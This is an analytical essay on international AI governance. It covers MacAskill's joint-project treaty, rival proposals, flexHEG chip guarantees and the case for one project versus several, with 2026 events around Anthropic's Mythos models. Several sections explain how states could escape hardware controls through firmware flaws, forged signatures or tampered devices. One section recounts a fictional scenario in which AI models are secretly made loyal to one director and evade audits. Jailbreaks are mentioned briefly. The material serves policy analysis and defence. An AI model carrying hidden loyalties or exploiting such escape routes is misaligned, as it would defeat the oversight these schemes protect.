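MacAskill replies that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little. Asking for so little makes the plan more feasible, but it also weakens the reason for it. Of the plan's parts, the kill switches would constrain an American government most, and he thinks it might reject them. Still, a few vetoes could be worth having even if the United States controlled everything else. A president with no wish to become a dictator loses little by promising that the AI will not be loyal to any one person, and that promise would hinder a successor who did want to become one.

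Without a joint project, the partners may have no say at all. According to Brookings, an American export-control directive in June 2026 ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. MacAskill's treaty might not prevent a repeat. It requires two thirds of the votes to deploy a model, but its list of major decisions does not include withdrawing one, so the United States could probably withdraw a model alone.

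### Doubts and replies

MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but he worries that it is untried and could be bureaucratic and make poor decisions. The project could move too slowly and fall behind its competitors, or lose control of its AI through incompetence. Involving more countries also makes secrets harder to keep. A single project could concentrate power more, and produce less innovation, than well-regulated private companies would.

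He has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would be fairly muted, in which case a monopoly would provide less valuable time and the first project would be less likely to end up ruling the world. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI that does what people want, which would reduce the need for that time.

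One early reader objected that the plan amounts to a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, who the reader said would have 67% of the votes. That is the share of all nine founding countries, but the complaint still applies to them. If every share were voted, they could pass any major decision without any outside votes, although they have fewer than a tenth of the world's people. Another reader defended the plan against MacAskill's own worry about concentrated power. The reader argued that one company might pull far ahead of the rest, and that even if several stayed level, their chief executives could all be American and would probably be more of a clique than the leaders of nine countries.

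### Earlier and rival designs

A project under the United Nations would have more legitimacy than a club of nine and would be more likely to include China. MacAskill thinks it would be less feasible because it would require more concessions to authoritarian states and could get stuck in the Security Council. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). This proposal is more modest than a jointly owned project, since the body would supervise AI that others own and build.

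Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had earlier proposed a much stricter monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, with a single secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, and a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere else. (MacAskill's limit, proposed a little over two years later, is a thousand times higher.) Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would restrict chip exports to countries that did not comply. The facility would start with systems no more capable than existing ones, and would stop whenever it could not prove that the next step was safe. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree. They also give no voting rule, and suggest that some members might have no access to the most advanced research. The plan therefore has no stated protection against the most powerful member taking control of the world's only advanced AI laboratory.

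The "CERN for AI" proposals are named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory that would aim to make AI trustworthy and strengthen Europe's economy. The laboratory would cost €30 to 35 billion over its first three years. A board of member countries would have ultimate control, and two independent expert boards would monitor its mission and its decisions about scaling and deployment. The first members would be EU and associated European countries, together with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Without the United States, no member would be as dominant as the United States would be in MacAskill's plan, but the laboratory would also lack a monopoly, so it could not gain time by slowing down.

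Copying CERN closely would also make secrets hard to keep. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, praises CERN for bringing scientists together and then sending them home with what they have learned. That works well for spreading knowledge of physics, but it would be bad for a project that is trying to stay ahead of everyone else.

Since then, more proposals have come from "middle powers", countries with substantial resources that cannot match the United States or China alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. It argues that countries without their own leading models must either depend on foreign ones or fall behind. According to the paper, these countries could probably build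 models near the frontier within a few years if they pooled their chips, data and researchers, though keeping up would take much more money. It also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of them may already work for American companies, however, and would have to be willing to leave. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose starting smaller, with a few countries co-owning computing power and models for jobs such as monitoring biological threats.

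Brookings recommends that middle powers share large training runs and computing infrastructure, with each country controlling how it uses the results, and advises them against trying to match the superpowers. The aim is to give them enough bargaining power to depend on a foreign supplier without having to obey it. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, while European and national funds can plausibly provide tens of billions.

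Others doubt that such projects could withstand pressure from Washington. Leicht complains in *The Moonshot* that nobody who wants a middle power to reach the frontier has worked out how to protect the attempt from American coercion and from voters at home. Some strategists want Europe to contribute its industrial strengths and rely on American models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that this would lead to further capture. MacAskill's plan raises a similar worry, because the partners would probably pay American companies to do the work.

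On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory for open research. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion, and private partners including the American chip company AMD have committed €800 million over five years. The countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. The laboratory is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its initial budget is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a CERN for AI would need in its first three years.

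## The case for building shared rules into AI chips

A government that controls a data centre can disconnect a kill switch, and whoever hosts a running model may be able to copy its weights. MacAskill's plan has both problems because the host has so much power over the hardware. The host would have less power if the chips themselves enforced the agreement.

The most developed proposal of this kind is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, which are tamper-resistant processors that make an AI chip follow agreed rules or prove that it has followed them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea and is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency.

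### Why chips are a lever

Chips are easier to control than model weights, because anyone with a file of weights can copy it in seconds, while each chip has to be manufactured, shipped and powered. Training a leading model takes a vast number of specialised chips, known as accelerators, in data centres that are hard to hide. Few companies can make these chips, and Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no single state has the whole supply chain for the most advanced ones. States could therefore count the chips, inspect them, and agree on what goes into them before they leave the factory.

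One objection is that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the most capable models will still come from large data centres. The owners of those data centres could then use the models to defend against whatever smaller groups can build. This is a reasonable defence of rules for the most advanced AI, but it would not help an agreement meant to prevent anyone from ever having a particular ability.

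Chips could also enforce multi-party authorization directly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could block any large new training run until several states had signed their approval. Aarne and Petrie suggest that within a single country, hardware that guarantees the chain of command could also help keep a largely automated army under civilian control.

### How the device works

A small extra chip, the *guarantee processor*, sits beside the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours a design in which everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this processor. It can therefore monitor the accelerator's work without anyone having to trust the company that made the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think the network card, which connects each machine to the rest of the data centre, is the most promising part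 to adapt, because it can often be swapped for another manufacturer's.

Suppose the rule is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Each processor counts its own accelerator's operations and attaches a signed record to any result it sends on. Adding these records together could count the same operations twice. For example, if chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, B may do 1,000 more and send its result back marked 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000. Each chip therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and replaces an entry only when a higher figure arrives. For a million chips, this log would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

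A developer could still cheat by disguising the results of one training run as fresh data for the next. One defence is to block the use of outside data for three months unless an auditor has vouched for it. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs in a row, and the delays between them would add up to more than two years.

Both chips sit inside a sealed enclosure with a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors detect, and a battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power. When they detect a breach, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign claims or decrypt anything. It could also destroy the accelerator, for instance with a surge of stored electricity. The circuit that does this would be separate from the guarantee processor so that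 nobody could trigger it remotely. Cooling is difficult because a single accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that removes it has to pass through the same walls that keep attackers out.

The guarantee processor can also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only certain other sealed devices can read them. This would fill the gap in plans to split a key between states, because the keyholders could unlock the model inside sealed chips without giving the host a readable copy. A country with a leading model could also put it on a partner's chips. The partner could use the model privately, and nobody could take it back, but the partner could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

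Finally, the states that share control can change the rules. The device stores a *public key* for each state, which lets it check that state's digital signature but not forge one. It installs new firmware (the processor's built-in software) only with valid signatures from enough different states.

### Proving compliance or enforcing it

States could use these devices in two ways. In a *verification-based* agreement, a state promises not to train models above some size, and its chips produce signed evidence that it has kept the promise. The evidence can be just a statement that a training run stayed under the limit, so a company need not reveal how it builds its models. The chips don't block any training runs, so if a state breaks its promise or stops supplying evidence, the others have to respond themselves, for example by imposing sanctions or abandoning the limit too.

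In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips block forbidden work. No state can leave the agreement quickly, because no state can rewrite the rules alone. A smuggled chip still has the restrictions, which a verification-based agreement can't ensure. A state with its own chip factories could leave by making unrestricted chips, but that would take time, during which the other members could react.

Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which an owner voluntarily locks its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and can't undo the lock early. Rivals could make matching commitments and renew them well before they ran out, so a failure to renew would give everyone some warning.

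Enforcement requires more of the hardware than verifying past behaviour, for which it may be enough that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. To guarantee future behaviour, the device has to disable the accelerator before an attacker can get round the rules.

The rules are also hard to write. A chip can count operations, but it can't detect whether someone searching a program for security holes intends to fix or exploit them. A developer might also get around a size limit by combining several smaller networks, each below the limit, into one large system, though Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system less capable. Aarne and Petrie therefore think chips might enforce a few clear prohibitions while states use verification for everything else.

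Partners who want a share of control need enforced rules, because verification lets them see what the strongest member is doing but not stop it.

### Who can change the rules

Aarne and Petrie propose a simple way to update an enforced ruleset. A few major states or blocs act as *approvers*, and all of them must sign each new rule. Smaller states could share one approver's signature. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip whose update has expired stops working until its owner installs another. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a majority can extend the old one.

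Unanimity prevents a group of states from using the rules against another state. Without it, they could slow down a type of chip that only their rival uses, or threaten to do so until the rival shared its technology. But unanimity also lets the approver least worried about a danger decide whether there will be a rule against it.

Expiry dates limit how long an owner can avoid a new restriction, because the owner can put off an update only until the previous one expires. The chip then shuts down by itself, without a signal that the owner could block. This works even in a data centre with no internet connection, since the chip has its own clock and updates can arrive by any route.

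But if rules expire, an approver could refuse to sign anything and let everyone's chips stop. The power to extend old rules removes this threat, but it can also be abused. Suppose three approvers agree on a stricter rule, and one then secretly signs an extension of the old rule for some of its own data centres. The chips there would keep following the old rule and could not detect that a newer one existed. The number of signatures needed for an extension determines which of these abuses is easier.

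| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can stop the chips by refusing to sign | Who can secretly keep the old rules going |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | All three together | Any one |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Any one | All three together |

Under majority approval, the middle row of the table, two approvers could still threaten the third with a shutdown, though Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this as a way to make a powerful state share the benefits of AI. To make secret extensions harder, they suggest having chips prove which version they are running, but an owner could claim to have lost the chips that failed to do so. They also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody could issue two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

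### Voting instead of unanimity

The main alternative is to let an update pass with k of n votes, where some states may have more votes than others. As with any threshold rule, a state can block an update alone only if it has more than n−k votes. (Aarne and Petrie write "at least n-k", which is one vote too few.)

They expect every major state to insist on enough votes to block decisions, which would in effect make its approval necessary. A state might accept fewer votes if it was unsure which country would end up ahead, because a supermajority could also restrain a country that was becoming too powerful.

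Voting is also risky because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an update can change who may approve later updates and how many votes those updates need. Under a seven-of-ten rule, states with seven votes could use one update to take away everyone else's votes. Unanimity prevents this, because no approver can lose its vote without approving the change.

### Limits on the approvers' power

A unanimous group of governments could still agree on rules that were bad for everybody else. Aarne and Petrie suggest adding a *baseline ruleset* later, which would take over when an update expired and would always allow small computations. They compare it to a bill of rights, because governments could not use the chips to ban small models they disliked. If the baseline also allowed people to run existing models, a deadlock between approvers would halt AI research without switching off hospitals' or companies'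 systems. But nobody could force owners to install a correction to the baseline, so any loophole in it might be permanent.

A stricter safeguard is a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would install an update only if it gave them more freedom. This would stop governments from tightening their control later, but also from responding to a new danger.

David "davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with flexHEGs and co-wrote the first report, originally had a more ambitious design in mind. The devices would check every rule themselves, without reporting to any authority, and the first ruleset would forbid later ones from requiring such reports. The report concludes that this is probably infeasible for now. It argues that so much trust in untested hardware probably couldn't be justified, and that forbidding reporting in all future rules would require defining "reporting"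 precisely enough for a chip to recognise it. The report also calls it doubtful that governments would bind themselves in this way.

Simpler protections are available. States could put the devices only in specialised AI chips, not in personal phones and computers. If chips needed a licence to operate, a licence from any one of several states could be enough, so an owner would lose the use of its chips only if all of those states refused.

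### When one state escapes the rules

The worst case Aarne and Petrie describe comes from the same unanimity rule that protects states from one another. Suppose states A, B and C are the approvers, and their chips block any training run above 10²⁷ operations. A's engineers find a firmware flaw that lets them switch off the limit on all of A's chips, and A secretly starts a much larger run.

When B and C find out, they want to remove the limit from their own chips to avoid falling behind. But changing the rules requires A's signature, and A refuses. B and C can extend the old rules by majority vote, which keeps their chips running but also keeps the limit in force. If the scheme didn't allow extensions, A could let the rules expire, and B's and C's chips would stop completely. B and C could look for the same flaw or start making unrestricted chips, but A would gain ground in the meantime.

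If A had to break open its chips one by one, the others might catch up. A software flaw is more dangerous because it could free a huge number of chips at once. AI has made such flaws easier to find. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software researchers pointed it at. The flexHEG designers could use similar models to find flaws before the chips went on sale. But the state with the best AI, which the others would most want to restrain, might also be the most likely to find any flaws the designers missed.

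One remedy would be to require all three signatures to add a restriction but only two to remove one. Petrie and Aarne's update process allows different thresholds for different kinds of change. B and C could then lift the limits on their own chips as soon as they caught A. But any two approvers could also end the limits whenever they liked. The approvers would also have to define what counts as removing a restriction, since an update that allowed larger runs on only one model of chip would favour whoever owned the most chips of that model.

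Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this worst case could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. They expect a verification-based agreement to be more stable, and support this with a simple game-theoretic model. If A broke such an agreement, B and C could respond as soon as they found out, because nothing in their chips would stop them. Aarne and Petrie may well be right, but then the kind of agreement states are more likely to accept gives B and C no veto. They could see A break the agreement, but would then have to race against it.

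### Why rivals might trust the design

None of this works unless rival states believe that the device contains no *backdoor*, a hidden weakness that its designer can exploit. Publishing the design helps, since anyone can study it and compare it with randomly chosen chips. But people who study the design may still not know why the designer made each choice.

The resulting suspicion can last a long time, as it did with a widely used set of codes. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of *elliptic curves*, mathematical objects that computers use to sign and protect data. Each curve came from a starting number, or seed, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Anyone could check that a seed produced its curve, but outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve that only it could break. *Cloud of suspicion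 lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that there was good reason for suspicion, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

The explanation turned out to be innocent. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds were "just timestamps", or more exactly, the output of an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes rewriting the method to verify the result. The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has yet explained how the agency chose between them, but a backdoor now looks much less likely. Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the curves. Still, settling the question took 26 years, although a page of notes could have answered it in 2000.

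Aarne and Petrie recommend that rival states review a flexHEG design together and justify every choice. The curves are a good argument for doing this at the start, while the people who made the choices can still explain them. The enclosure may need to be designed jointly from scratch, because physical security is less mature than cryptography.

### Duplicate processors and factory checks

If rivals can't build a guarantee processor together, each bloc could build its own to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had a matching one. Each bloc could also make its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device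 as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude.

This is a 2-of-2 rule in hardware, with the usual weakness that either side can block. A bloc could secretly design its processor to disagree on command, giving it an off switch for its rival's data centres. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following any two that agree. That would remove the off switch but let two colluding makers overrule the third.

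Someone could also tamper with the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart a random sample, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state had slipped in m faulty devices, the chance that at least one would end up in the sample is

1 − 0.999ᵐ.

The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them and more than 99% if there are 5,000. A state that wanted to train a large forbidden model would need many faulty chips, so it would probably get caught. But someone stealing a finished model might need only one faulty device, and the chance that the sample includes it is 0.1%. Protection against theft would have to come mostly from other checks, such as monitoring the factory and sending devices to buyers at random.

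### Forged signatures

The approvers' signatures are another possible weak point. If one state could forge the signatures of all the others, it could change the rules alone, whatever the threshold.

Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for such signatures and had survived years of expert review. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

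No working system depended on HAWK. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) adds that the attack doesn't extend to the other candidates for the standard, or to the wider family of methods HAWK belongs to. Quantum-resistant signatures therefore remain an option, but control of the world's AI chips shouldn't depend on just one method, since a state that discovered such a flaw might keep it secret. Each approver could sign every update twice, using methods based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

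### The hardware that exists

When Petrie and Aarne surveyed the hardware in April 2025, they found many of the necessary parts but no complete system. Nvidia had an early version of *confidential computing*, which encrypts a chip's work and lets the chip prove what software it is running. It did not yet work across several servers, which training a large model would require, and Nvidia did not claim it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. IBM and Private Machines sold four sealed devices with the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware. Nobody was publicly known to have broken into them, but Petrie and Aarne thought a determined state could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

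They wanted flexHEGs to be ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. By their own estimate, that looks unachievable for devices built into the chips themselves. They estimate that adding the device to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work in earnest, so one that started in December 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

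Adding devices to existing machines would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version based on a modified network card, and that an enclosure that reveals tampering could be ready in one to three years. Such an enclosure would suit a verification-based agreement but would not be enough for enforced rules, because a state that no longer cared about getting caught could break it open.

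### Chips already in use

Each year of delay also adds to the stock of unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips based on manufacturers' sales records, followed by random inspections. The census should find most of the chips, because a fairly small number of large companies own the vast majority. Owners might return some to have devices fitted. Gaming chips could probably be exempt, since they are too scattered for anyone to gather enough of them unnoticed.

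Chips that governments own are a harder problem. Aarne and Petrie admit that proving no state has a secret data centre would be very difficult, especially as governments may be able to make companies falsify records. A state could also report chips as lost and move them somewhere secret. So for the first few years, a state with many older chips could accept strict rules for new ones and keep training models on the old ones.

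## The case against a single shared project

A jointly owned project, even one with rules built into its chips, would put the best models, researchers and computing power in one place. Anyone who wanted sole control would then have to capture only one organisation. Some people therefore think it is safer for several companies and governments to develop advanced AI separately. Each can inspect, outbid or resist the others, and they don't have to agree on a charter first.

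Forethought has published arguments on both sides. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, but in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar think merging Western AI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely, and insist only that nobody should be confident a merger would be good.

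### What rivals can do for one another

To find a secret loyalty in an AI system, auditors may need AI about as capable as the developer's, which a close rival would have. Forethought argues in its 2025 report on coups that if there were only one project, nobody outside it would know nearly as much about hiding and detecting loyalties. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might share the loyalty they were looking for.

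The report illustrates this with a fictional "Project Prometheus", in which the US government centralises AI development in 2030. The director, Nathan Reeves, secretly makes every later model loyal to himself. Outsiders test the models rigorously but don't detect this loyalty, because they are so far behind the project. After the army deploys the models, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

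Rival developers could also monitor one another's systems once an army was using them. Forethought wants armies to have several suppliers of robots, so that one disloyal supplier could not stage a coup. The suppliers must not all rely on the same developer's AI, or that developer could subvert every robot. But there may be only about three leading developers. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped GPQA Diamond, a difficult test. With three suppliers, each would provide about a third of the force, far more than the tenth that Davidson thinks might be enough for a coup. Preventing a coup by one supplier would then depend on the other two resisting it.

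Competition also gives companies a reason to share what they build, because a developer that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to competitors that release theirs. A single project would have no competitors, so it would lack this incentive. Its charter could require it to share, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that sharing would then be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project could more easily stop sharing.

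A lone project would also be a single point of failure for the government and the army. If its models had a secret loyalty or a security flaw, every ministry and weapon that used them would have it too.

Most of this argument concerns a national project. Reeves's plan would be harder to carry out in a joint project, because auditors from nine governments would not all answer to the same leader. MacAskill's treaty would give the joint project a monopoly, which would allow time for safety work. But the treaty would also stop the auditors' countries from training a comparable system without permission, so the auditors would have no independent AI and would have to examine the project's AI with the project's own tools.

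Separate development, however, gives more people the chance to seize power. Suppose the head of each leading project has a 10% chance of trying. With three independent projects, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Three projects are therefore safer than one only if rivalry cuts each attempt's chance of success to roughly a third of what it would be for a lone project. That is plausible if the rivals have similar AI, but much less so if one is far ahead. The comparison may also understate the risk from a single project, since its greater power would attract more people who wanted to seize it.

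### Making a central project safer

Forethought also gives advice on how to build a central project, in case other dangers make one necessary. It prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and wants several organisations to be able to sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the work. Formal rules would forbid using the AI for the political gain of a person or party, and no official could decide too much alone.

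A joint project is arguably a better central project than a national one because it would include oversight by allies. Davidson and Hadshar still doubt that any checks they have seen are nearly strong enough, because a project with enormous power could start ignoring them. MacAskill's kill switches are one answer to that problem, if the US government would accept them.

### Who should have a dangerous capability

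Sharing access is another way to keep AI from concentrating power, and it can work with one project or several. But some abilities are dangerous no matter who has them. If only a president's staff can use an AI that breaks into military computers, they could use it in a coup, but giving everyone access would include terrorists and hostile states.

Forethought warns that withholding a dangerous capability from everyone works only if nobody can get round the guardrails, because one person who did would have exclusive access. It recommends giving dangerous capabilities to several trusted parties, such as auditors and both the executive and legislative branches of government, and having more than one party monitor how these are used. How widely to share depends on the capability.

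| Capability | Forethought's advice |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Don't share widely, and have several government bodies oversee the work |
| Hacking | Start with those who secure critical systems, then widen access |
| AI research | Share with the developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and planning | Usually share widely |

Defenders and attackers search for flaws in the same way, so anyone monitoring hacking tools has to check whether users repair the flaws they find.

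### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model for defence and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay.

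This broadly follows Forethought's advice on hacking, except that one company chose the recipients. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie object that Anthropic was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They accept that the company was trying to act responsibly and that starting with the makers of widely used software made sense. But they argue that about fifty companies can't replace the expertise of people who work on medical devices, industrial controls or regional banks. They want independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics and civil society. One reader replied that misuse would become more likely once professors shared the model with their students.

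The US government soon wanted a say as well. In the spring it objected to Anthropic's next expansion of access, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that compute was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and that in most cases it could affect more than 100 million people.

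Germany's central bank had meanwhile called on the EU to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos model, arguing that banks could not otherwise test their defences properly, as The Next Web reported. The European Commission tried for weeks to get access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, while OpenAI offered the Commission's AI Office its own cybersecurity model. This supports the case for having several developers, since a customer refused by one could turn to another. At the start of June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would join the Mythos programme.

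On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and a newer Mythos model, Mythos 5, for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way round a model's safeguards, but it thought the technique revealed nothing that other public models couldn't find. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. According to Fortune (2026), many Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" over American AI.

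Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and had given the authorities the partners' details (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

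Access has since become more open. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access to its cybersecurity tools, and security teams can apply for them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security and life-science organisations can use the latest model at about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. The public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, though Forethought would want several parties to do the monitoring.

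These organisations reached the model through services run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so they could use it but not control it. Access that the supplier or its government can withdraw in an evening is a weak check on either of them. Rivalry between the two American companies did not restrain the US government, since both restricted their models in the same month.

### Racing, and the end of the balance

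The usual objection to separate development is that a company has a reason to cut its safety tests short if it expects a competitor to release a better model next month. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could prevent much of this without merging the companies. They add that competition can encourage safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. They are less sure how a single project would affect the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead and leave more time to slow down later, but China might respond by pooling its own chips and trying harder to steal the project's weights.

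Some people who want to spread power widely also want a way to slow everyone down. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, but in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) they also call for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, since companies and countries find it hard to escape competition. OpenAI profits from a market with several developers, so its support for one is weak evidence that such a market is good. Its call for a body that could slow its own work is stronger evidence, although the proposal doesn't commit the company to anything.

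A lead in automated AI research could also end the balance between rivals. Suppose one developer is three months ahead, and automation makes its research ten times faster. When the second developer automates its own research three months later, the first is ahead by thirty months of progress at the old pace, ten times its original lead. The leader could widen the gap further by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would decide what happened next. It might publish the weights or give them to political leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

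The leading developers seem to have stayed fairly close in capability so far. Within about a month of the Mythos Preview announcement, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, comparable to Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

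Anthropic's own comparison from November 2026 is more mixed. On FrontierSWE, a coding test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 56.3% but behind the newer Fable 5.2 at 69.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat all of them on a test of business tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The lead varies a good deal from task to task, and one new model can change who is ahead.

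These comparisons cover only models that the companies have announced. A coup would depend on the best model a company has, announced or not, and outsiders could learn too late that one developer had pulled far ahead. One partial remedy is the US executive order of 2 June 2026, which asks companies to give the government 30 days' early access to new models, according to France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique. That would help officials notice a lead, but it would also give the government a head start over everyone else.

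Restricting access may also widen the gaps. Developers can narrow a gap by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Conseil thinks Chinese laboratories almost certainly used it to catch up with American models. If the leading developers stop selling their best models to the public, the others will have fewer good outputs to train on.

### Building no superintelligence at all

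Others think nobody should build *superintelligence* (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything), either alone or jointly. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The MAGIC proposal, which he co-wrote in 2023, made an exception for one joint facility. A complete ban would remove that exception.

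The urgency makes sense if automated research could put one project beyond anyone's reach, because a ban agreed after that would come too late. A more general reason to prefer a ban is that joint projects and rival developers can help stop one person from commanding a superintelligence, but neither helps much if the system obeys no one. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which is a much easier problem than controlling a system far more capable than its makers.

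However, a ban needs someone to enforce it. Inspectors would have to count chips, visit data centres and decide what to do about a state that refused them entry. If one country did this alone, it could exempt itself, so the inspectors would need to answer to several states. They would also need a way to tighten any limit on training runs as better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous. Agreeing on how to do that raises the same questions about votes and vetoes as a joint project does.

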